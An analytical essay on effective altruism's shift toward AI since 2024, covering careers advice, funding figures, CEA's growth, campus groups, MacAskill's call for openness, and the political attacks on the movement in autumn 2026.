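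Her complaint is a bigger problem for Koehler's argument than for MacAskill's. Koehler says that a moral community helps people resist money and status, but if most of EA's recruits go to rich companies, the community may not be helping enough. David Manheim adds that friendships within the community seem to have made people less able to oppose the companies. Koehler could answer that some recruits join because they think they can make the companies safer. Whether that counts as resisting the incentives or giving in to them depends largely on what someone thinks of companies like Anthropic.

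Part of MacAskill's agenda would lead more people to work at AI companies anyway. A few employees there decide what character AI systems have, so someone who wants to influence that directly has a good reason to apply. But campaigning against secret loyalties or for AI rights doesn't require working for an AI company, and Elmore's criticism would apply less to effective altruists who do that.

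## Where people, money and teaching have gone since 2024

Organizations around effective altruism publish figures that are a partial test of the arguments so far. Since 2024 they have put much more into AI, but global health has grown quickly too. They publish fewer figures on the problems MacAskill wants to add, because they often count these problems as part of AI safety or don't count them at all.

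### Careers and the list of problems

In March 2025, seven months before MacAskill published his memo, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It thought companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, and it didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well alongside its other topics. Its older articles on other subjects stayed online but became less prominent. Its job board kept listing other kinds of jobs but set a higher bar for them.

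Staff at 80,000 Hours now ask about each project, "How much does this work help make AI go better?" Work on nuclear weapons or pandemics can pass that test, as can work on alignment. *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a newcomer's complaint about the lack of consultation, reports that the organisation planned to make roughly 80% of its new content about AGI. This is a second-hand account of a plan, so it doesn't show how much of the content has been about AGI.

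One reader, Rocky, welcomed the new focus but wanted it in a separate organization, because nobody could quickly replace a careers service that had built up 13 years of experience and trust. Rocky added that if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear risk need to do their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast. A staff member replied that a separate website was still possible, but that the existing one didn't reflect how urgent they thought AI was.

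Some of the alternatives have since gained funding. Coefficient Giving's fund for effective giving and careers has made over 60 grants worth more than $30 million since 2022, and Coefficient Giving nearly tripled the fund's budget from 2025 to 2026. The fund supports Probably Good, which advises people in any cause, and two networks for doctors and other professionals.

80,000 Hours also broadened its view of AI problems in June 2025, when it added AI-enabled power grabs to its main list. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it said that power grabs might be even more important for newcomers to consider than AI takeover, because so few people work on them. It wasn't sure how likely or severe power grabs would be, and said the problem might look less pressing after more research.

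The short menu on 80,000 Hours' website now lists six of MacAskill's eleven additions: concentration of power, digital minds, gradual disempowerment, s-risks, AI tools for decision-making and space governance. It still includes factory farming and global health. AI character and epistemic disruption have no separate headings. The largest careers organization has therefore moved a long way towards MacAskill's list, though adding a heading to a website takes much less money and effort than creating a job.

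The work behind the headings is still at an early stage. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* describes itself as an interim overview and warns readers not to treat it as a consensus. Some people who worry about extreme power concentration fear the head of an AI company, and others fear a head of state. The profile's author wants to know how much of the danger comes from deliberate power grabs and how much from people gradually losing their economic value.

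80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many of the other risks. The effective altruism movement's own website puts the number of alignment researchers at a few thousand. On either estimate, far more people work on alignment than on many of the other risks.

### What funders paid for

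Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It directed over $1 billion that year, up more than 50% from 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the 2024 amount.

Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, explains that better models had made experiments on them more useful, so the field was short of money and people rather than promising ideas. Berger spent years running the global health side and kept half expecting AI progress to slow down. He now assumes by default that fast progress will continue. The principles-first position is supposed to produce this kind of change of mind.

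*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, counts about $400 million in public AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025. A Coefficient employee had given the same figure for global health and wellbeing. If both figures are about right, the movement's largest funder split most of its money roughly evenly between the two. The comparison is rough because the bulletin's total includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general and leaves out grants that Coefficient didn't publish.

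The bulletin also guesses what the main AI safety funders will give in 2026.

| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | None shown |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Double the rise from year-end to June |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A guess based on its grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion to all causes |
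| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | An announced range of $20–40 million |

These five would go from $525 million to about $1.7 billion, but well over half of that depends on the unexplained figure for Coefficient. Berger wrote in March 2026 that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, since helping to start new organizations takes staff time and moves little money at first. He hoped it would increase anyway. The other four would still give almost six times as much as in 2025.

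The bulletin counts AI welfare as part of AI safety, so it doesn't show how much of this reaches the problems MacAskill wants to add, or whether AI welfare is taking money from alignment. Longview runs a fund for digital minds, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, lists AI welfare among its priorities. Funders evidently separate safety from the wider agenda less sharply than people do when they argue about it.

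Global health has meanwhile received the largest single commitment, $1 billion from Coefficient to GiveWell in July 2026. According to a post on the EA Forum, this raised an earlier commitment of $175 million for 2026, and Coefficient said it might be a one-off. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, and its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) predicts a total of around $1 billion for 2026. People who want the movement to return to its classic causes have good reason to complain that discussion of global health has dried up, but the funding has continued.

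Animal welfare grew from a much smaller base. CEA's Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined. CEA kept its Long-Term Future Fund, which funds AI safety work, among other things, in maintenance mode while it looked for someone to run it.

Coefficient has also begun to fund the approach MacAskill suggested to people who care most about poverty. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call for proposals on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, with $10–30 million available and a closing date in August 2026. Applicants could propose research, policy work or field-building to help people in poorer countries gain from AI and avoid its harms. Coefficient said the call was not for building new AI health tools. The maximum of $30 million is about 3% of what Coefficient directed in 2025.

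So far nearly everything has grown at once, and Berger expects almost every Coefficient fund to have a bigger budget in 2026. This weakens, at least for now, the fear that the wider agenda must take money from safety. But Berger says new and existing grantees do compete for grantmakers' time.

### Donations from shares in AI companies

MacAskill expects the billions of dollars in new donations to come from hundreds of people. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he writes that their shares might rise another tenfold or more if transformative AI arrives within ten years. Berger also expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy.

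Torres (2026), who considers effective altruism a dangerous cult, agrees with its supporters about the scale of the money. In September, Torres warned in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that Anthropic might soon go public, and that this would send "billions and billions of dollars" to the movement. The agreement makes this prediction more credible, but both sides may be repeating the same common knowledge about who owns the shares.

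The amount depends on the share price, when staff can sell, how many of them keep their promises, and what they choose to support. Wealth from AI doesn't automatically go to the movement's priorities, let alone MacAskill's. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has announced $130 million in grants for causes that include life sciences and support for communities.

If 300 people gave $10 million each, the total would be $3 billion, about three times what Coefficient directed in 2025. If 15% of that went to MacAskill's new fields over five years, they would get $90 million a year, enough to employ 450 people at $200,000 each. That is more than nine times the number of people Birnbaum estimates work full-time on digital minds. On these invented but modest numbers, the new fields would run out of suitable people long before money.

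The history of MATS, the AI safety fellowship, shows how such a field can start. In 2019 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, made a first grant of $250,000 to a side project of some Stanford students. The program had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes cohorts of around 100 several times a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety. Berger tells this as a success story and doesn't mention grants that failed. But early grants for AI welfare would presumably look just as unpromising as the first MATS grant did.

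### Who takes part in effective altruism

*CEA is growing again* (Li 2026) reports that 20–25% more people took part in the Centre's programmes in 2025 than in 2024, after two years of moderate decline. The target was 7.5–10% growth. The Centre sorts people into tiers, from the merely curious to those in high-impact jobs. Several percentages in Li's tables don't match the counts beside them, apparently because some rows give the new number as a percentage of the old one instead of the percentage increase, so the changes below come from the counts.

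| What CEA counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors who viewed three or more pages | 31,000 | 40,208 | +30% |
| Newsletter subscribers who clicked a link | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| People at virtual events | 1,230 | 2,630 | +114% |
| Graduates of online courses | 561 | 769 | +37% |
| People at EAGx conferences, which local organizers run | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
| People at EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
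| Forum users who read at least 20 posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |

The headline figure may overstate the movement's growth. The lowest tier grew from 47,000 people to 58,000, but that includes about 9,200 more website visitors, and reading three pages of a website doesn't mean someone has joined. Growth among more committed people is better evidence, and the tier that includes EA Global grew from 3,900 people to 4,900. The Centre kept the same admissions standard for the conference, and its like-for-like spending rose only 0.4%, to $20.5 million, so the growth didn't come simply from looser admissions or higher spending.

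The top tier, people in recognizably high-impact jobs who had recently taken part in a programme, grew from about 2,250 to 2,700. That estimate is partly an extrapolation because the Centre's data supplier failed in November. When a reader asked about career changes and donations, a new member of staff answered that measuring them was a top priority but that he was still learning. Li's figures also aren't broken down by cause, so although the Centre can say that EA is growing, they don't show whether the newcomers care about malaria, alignment or AI rights.

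The EA Forum did not grow while everything around it did. The former head of the Forum team writes in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that CEA cut the Forum's staff from about five full-time posts to about two in 2025, and to a little over one and a half in 2026. She thinks it is sensible to help more people put effective altruism into practice if the other half, working out how to do the most good, is healthy, but she isn't convinced that it is. MacAskill had made nearly the same complaint when he asked the movement to improve its culture before growing its membership, and CEA did the opposite in 2025. She expects CEA's strategy from 2027 to give more attention to working out how to do the most good.

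For 2026 the Centre aimed for 10–15% growth in each tier, less than it achieved in 2025, because it wanted to spend the year preparing for faster growth later.

### Campus groups

The AI safety groups that have often displaced EA groups at universities now get their funding through a separate organization. Open Philanthropy passed its support for EA groups to CEA, and in July 2025 it handed most of its AI safety groups to Kairos, which was founded in mid-2024 to bring talented people into AI safety. Kairos combined the existing grants and mentoring in one programme, Pathfinder.

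Kairos has grown much faster than CEA. In 2026 it raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. That funding averages $25 million a year, more than CEA spent on operations in 2025, though Kairos passes some of it on to student groups and CEA's figure excludes grants. Kairos's Pathfinder programme went from 15 student organizers a semester to over 100. Applications to SPAR, its part-time research programme, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Kairos says many of the extra applications were weak, and that applicants often mention the incidents of summer 2026 as their reason for applying.

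Introductory programmes at the EA groups that CEA supports had about 935 graduates in 2025, up from about 763, and the groups' highly engaged members rose from about 236 to 359. CEA also revived several lapsed groups, including Stanford's. These counts leave out groups that CEA doesn't support, so they don't show how often an AI safety group replaces an EA one. They do suggest that EA is growing on campus, though more slowly than AI safety.

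MacAskill's argument about students assumed about three years of preparation, but Kairos now thinks its most promising participants take five to nine months. It used to estimate one to three years for its best participants. The time has shortened mostly because people feel more urgency, and some have dropped out of university to start. At that pace, a student who joined in late 2026 could be working by the summer of 2027.

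Kairos's new estimate covers roughly the top 10% of participants in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, both of which it runs. Most students will take longer. But for the strongest ones, who matter most to both fields, delay is a much weaker reason to choose AI rights over alignment than MacAskill supposed. Kairos also identified around 80 people who found full-time jobs in core AI safety organizations after taking part, and it thinks many of them wouldn't have done so otherwise. It hasn't published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part.

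### How this compares with MacAskill's targets

MacAskill's target was for at least 30% of the curriculum to cover causes outside the usual list. In the introductory course that Robinson described in 2024, less common causes got only part of the final weeks. Li says the typical course lasts eight weeks, so that final part would be about two weeks long, and 30% of the course would be 2.4 weeks, more than the whole final part. The earlier week on whether this century could be the most important in history might also count towards the target, but the course would still have needed a substantial rewrite to reach it.

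Rewriting the course material would reach fewer people than the headline figure of 58,000. About 1,700 people graduated in 2025 from the Centre's online courses and the groups it supports, assuming nobody did both. More people probably learn about the new problems from 80,000 Hours' website. Mjreard's conversations with BlueDot graduates show only what some students remembered of its AI safety course, which may differ from the syllabus.

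MacAskill wanted 15% of the movement to work on the new fields now and 30% later, and at least half to keep those fields in mind as somewhere they might move in a few years. If each of the eleven fields he added has 30 full-time workers, in line with 80,000 Hours' estimate of "tens", and all of them are among the 2,700 people in CEA's top tier, they make up about 12% of that tier. These are generous assumptions. The true share is probably well below 12%, because the fields overlap, some of these workers have nothing to do with EA, and CEA's count misses many effective altruists with useful jobs. The movement seems to be some way short of 15% and very far from 30%.

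Online debate is harder to judge because Laing counted only the Forum's posts on global health, which doesn't show what share were about AI rights or space law. Counting posts by topic would take little work and would show whether the debate has moved towards the 50% MacAskill wanted.

Opinion is also poorly measured. The surveys that the animal-welfare fundraiser used date from 2023 and 2024, before the memo, so they can't show whether it persuaded anyone. The simplest way to find out whether effective altruists are taking on the whole AGI transition, or only the part they already worked on, would be to repeat the 2024 survey of people doing EA work with separate answers for misalignment, AI welfare and concentration of power.

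## Whether a public tie to AI helps or harms the movement

If effective altruists move much of their money and work towards AI, MacAskill thinks they should say so openly. In his 2025 memo he argued that the "PR mentality" of the years after FTX collapsed had failed even as public relations, and had made the movement worse at finding out what is true.

### Why MacAskill wants openness

He wrote that a couple of years of talk about EA's brand had produced little except a quieter online debate and a wider belief that the movement was finished. This may be too harsh, since CEA's programmes grew again in 2025, though nobody knows whether work on the brand contributed.

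MacAskill's worry about truth is more serious. People who first ask how an idea will affect the brand will sometimes drop true ideas. If the best projects do ten times as much good as ordinary ones, a small mistake about where to focus can waste most of the effort. He expects such mistakes to become more likely as AI produces new arguments and propaganda faster than people are used to.

He also thinks caution no longer helps much. People in EA once hoped that careful management would make nearly everyone like the movement. Then people on the left attacked its links to billionaires, people on the right attacked it over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and people in the technology industry attacked it when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. If the movement will be controversial anyway, one more unpopular opinion does less harm.

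Suppose each unpopular statement puts off a tenth of the people who have no view of EA. If 1,000 people have no view, it puts off 100. If earlier controversies have left only 300 without a view, it puts off 30. But those 300 may include the legislators whose votes decide a bill, so putting off 30 people could do as much harm as putting off 100.

MacAskill had the impression that EA's communicators play down its work on AI, which loses the movement credit for having noticed the subject early. He asked experienced effective altruists who work on AI to be open about their connection to the movement, even if that meant only a couple of podcasts or posts a year.

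### Silence and careful wording

A commenter on the memo said "PR mentality" can mean two things. One is suppressing ideas, such as concern for animals that may or may not be sentient. A person can keep quiet and still act on the concern, but if everyone keeps quiet, newcomers never hear the argument. The other is taking care over how an idea comes across, since some listeners may take "extinction from AI" to mean the extinction of jobs. The commenter thought EA suppressed ideas too much and took too little care in presenting them. MacAskill agreed that careful wording is important.

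The distinction is harder to apply when someone is choosing which subjects to raise rather than how to phrase a point. A campaigner who leaves digital minds out of a meeting about extinction is saying less than they believe. That seems fair if they write about digital minds elsewhere and would answer honestly if asked, but it becomes suppression if they would deny caring about them.

Rutger Bregman of the School for Moral Ambition sent MacAskill a message of support. He thought EA should be itself, as the Quakers were, and that the lessons of FTX were moral and practical. In his view, the best people join because the movement is morally serious, and people it doesn't suit can join other movements, including his own. Another commenter was less comfortable, and expected painful disruption if members spoke their minds without pressure to follow a party line.

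### The attacks of autumn 2026

A year later, the movement got far more publicity than MacAskill had called for. It had already drawn critical coverage in November 2025, when the Washington Examiner published an investigation of an EA-linked nonprofit that placed fellows in government offices. In September 2026, government officials joined in the criticism.

Warnings about AI followed the summer's incidents. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September in a post that got some 170 million views, according to *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material* by DataRepublican, a blogger hostile to the movement. DataRepublican recounts that right-wing influencers reacted to the warnings by suspecting a coordinated campaign, and that when they traced the money behind nonprofits such as METR, they kept finding links to effective altruism.

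Accounts differ on what happened next. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) emphasizes a New York Post story that linked a "group of woke elitists" to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others who wanted a slowdown. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* blames a Defense Department post that it calls seemingly unprompted.

That post, on the X account of the department's research office, read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported it on 15 September, along with two other attacks. Emil Michael, who runs the research office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said groups linked to EA were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump told the head of Nvidia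 that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax.

Mother Jones reports that Michael later spoke of "death-cult-like philosophies" and a campaign to frighten people into decisions that would benefit the leading companies. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described an organized effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, also quotes Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accusing the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to make the military submit. She gives no date, and he may have made the remark during the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

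The best-known attack is a memo obtained by Curi and Caputo (2026). They reported on 24 September, in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, that a political adviser who doesn't work at the White House wrote the memo and that it was circulating there. Others have called it a White House document. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families" and "possible machine minds over Americans", and listed abortion and veganism among their offences. The adviser also named Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built the movement's network.

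Some critics had no connection to Trump. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous. The New Republic argued from the left that EA, and longtermism especially, gives the very rich a moral excuse for their wealth. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Palantir, a military contractor, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

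The Economist put the movement on its cover in early October. In an editorial reprinted by the Hindustan Times, it treated the attacks on the movement as a sign of influence and accused the attackers of going after the people instead of the argument. Its own criticisms were better. It argued that nobody can accurately weigh the interests of trillions of unborn people, and that extinction is so terrible that in crude arithmetic even a small chance of it outweighs everyone alive now. It also worried that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley trust only themselves with AI. That last criticism applies to some of the problems on MacAskill's list, since an effective altruist who worries about AI-enabled coups ought to worry about a coup by people who share their views.

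### How effective altruists answered

Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, answered with the movement's record in global health. GiveWell estimates that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. Singer added that most people familiar with EA's ideas support them. That is encouraging for the movement, but people who have chosen to learn about an idea are more likely than others to like it. In his newspaper column *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer attributed the Trump administration's anger to the movement's concern with AI.

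Singer's answer is unlikely to persuade the memo's author, who also accused effective altruists of putting foreigners before citizens. Evidence that the movement saves children abroad will not win over someone with that complaint. It is more useful with people who had heard only about the movement's concern with shrimp and killer robots.

Olvera (2026), a former diplomat, wrote in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* on 8 October that much of the movement was staying silent while critics judged it by its loudest minority. The achievements she lists for the movement include bans on pesticides used in suicides, the removal of lead from paint, and early funding for campaigns to build more housing. She says that most people she knows in AI safety work on narrow problems such as computer chips and cybersecurity, and that only one wing thinks AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity.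 She suspects that many in that wing actually think the chance is smaller but "convey certainty to spur action".

She bases her suspicion about their motives on her own conversations and offers no survey of the field. Her 50% threshold also makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% isn't in the alarmed wing by her definition but would still have good reason to treat AI as an emergency. Her strongest argument is that if moderate effective altruists say nothing, journalists can quote only the others. MacAskill made much the same complaint a year earlier.

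CEA chose to speak publicly, and in AFP's report of 9 November Robinson said "We're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at the EA Global conference in New York in mid-October. AFP gives no attendance figure. Even record attendance would be weak evidence of the attacks' effect, since many attendees may have decided to go before September.

Robinson accepted that AI safety gets the most emphasis but said it would be false to equate EA with AI safety, because global health has received much more money for many years. But the gap has narrowed, because Coefficient Giving split its 2025 grants about evenly between AI safety and global health.

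The movement has no official spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that this is a good thing even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". A genetics researcher at the conference said AI had put him off a little when it became a major cause, but that he now thinks he was totally wrong. His experience fits both sides of the argument about newcomers, because the emphasis on AI discouraged him but didn't drive him away.

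### Effects that people have reported

The clearest damage so far has been to organizations that evaluate AI. World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a Chinese-language summary of a 6 October Washington Post report, says that Trump's allies were adopting some of the safety advocates' proposals while pushing the advocates aside. Sacks argued that professional auditors, not nonprofits, should oversee AI companies, and said METR was too close to Anthropic to be independent. Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced that it would set up an outside evaluation team with the consultancy Accenture. Trump also put Sacks and Michael on his new Super Intelligence Force.

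The order of events doesn't prove that Sacks's post caused Anthropic's decision. A company may also want a large consultancy for ordinary reasons. But if governments hand the work to general auditors who know less about AI, safety could suffer even though the idea of outside checks has gained acceptance.

Public opinion went the other way. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and writes that feeling against AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. thezvi's newsletter post *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. It still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues.

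These polls measure opinions about AI, not effective altruism. The rise followed Coxon's resignation and the summer's incidents, so nobody can tell whether the attacks helped it, slowed it or had no effect. Forlini asks whether the administration has given EA its biggest platform ever. CEA could partly answer that by publishing its monthly counts of website visitors and course applicants for 2026.

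The attacks have also reached universities. In November, The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* accused CEA of paying recent graduates to attend classes and pose as students while they recruit. If organizers hide who pays them, the complaint is fair, and the remedy is to disclose it. It is too early to know whether students are staying away.

### What the three positions can draw from it

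People who want AI safety to separate from EA can point to METR. As an evaluator, it needs officials to see it as neutral, and a link to a movement those officials despise makes that harder. But keeping its distance from EA did little for Anthropic. The memo still referred to "The Anthropic knot" and listed Daniela Amodei's marriage among the company's ties to EA.

Humans First, an AI campaign aimed at the American right, went further, attacking "Big Tech billionaires" in terms Trump's supporters would recognize. But the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced it to a project of the Center for AI Safety and to early money from Open Philanthropy. Since a new label doesn't hide old funders, separation would probably have to include money and staff to work, and most technical safety groups would struggle to replace the money.

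People who prefer the classic causes can argue that AI exposed the whole movement to attack, since critics of Amodei's warnings ended up attacking a movement that also funds malaria nets. But a public return to global health in 2025 wouldn't have protected it, because Open Philanthropy's reported $30 million donation to OpenAI in 2017 and the early ties to Anthropic would still be on record. The classic causes were also targets, as the memo mocked concern for shrimp and foreigners as well as concern for machines.

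MacAskill's prediction that EA would be controversial whatever it did has held up well. But he was too optimistic in thinking that a recent change in the cultural mood would make controversy much less damaging. A year later, the Pentagon was posting slogans against the movement. Before the attacks, most longtime effective altruists hadn't started speaking openly as he had proposed, so the events of that autumn can't show how the movement would have fared if they had.

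His wider agenda may make attacks easier because it includes AI welfare. One of the memo's best lines was on that subject, and some powerful people already reject the idea. The Blaze's *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (2026), a conservative essay, praises Microsoft for a new code of conduct that rules out the possibility that AI models deserve welfare or rights. An effective altruist who campaigns openly for AI welfare could therefore make it harder for a safety group to get a hearing in Washington. But if effective altruists kept quiet, companies would settle the question while hardly anyone argued the other side.

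Openness also harms some people much more than others. A researcher at Forethought or an organizer at CEA loses little by saying what they believe, since their work consists of making arguments and their ties to EA are already public. An auditor or a civil servant may lose access they need to do their job. Even so, the auditor shouldn't deny the connection, because critics will find it in the grant records.
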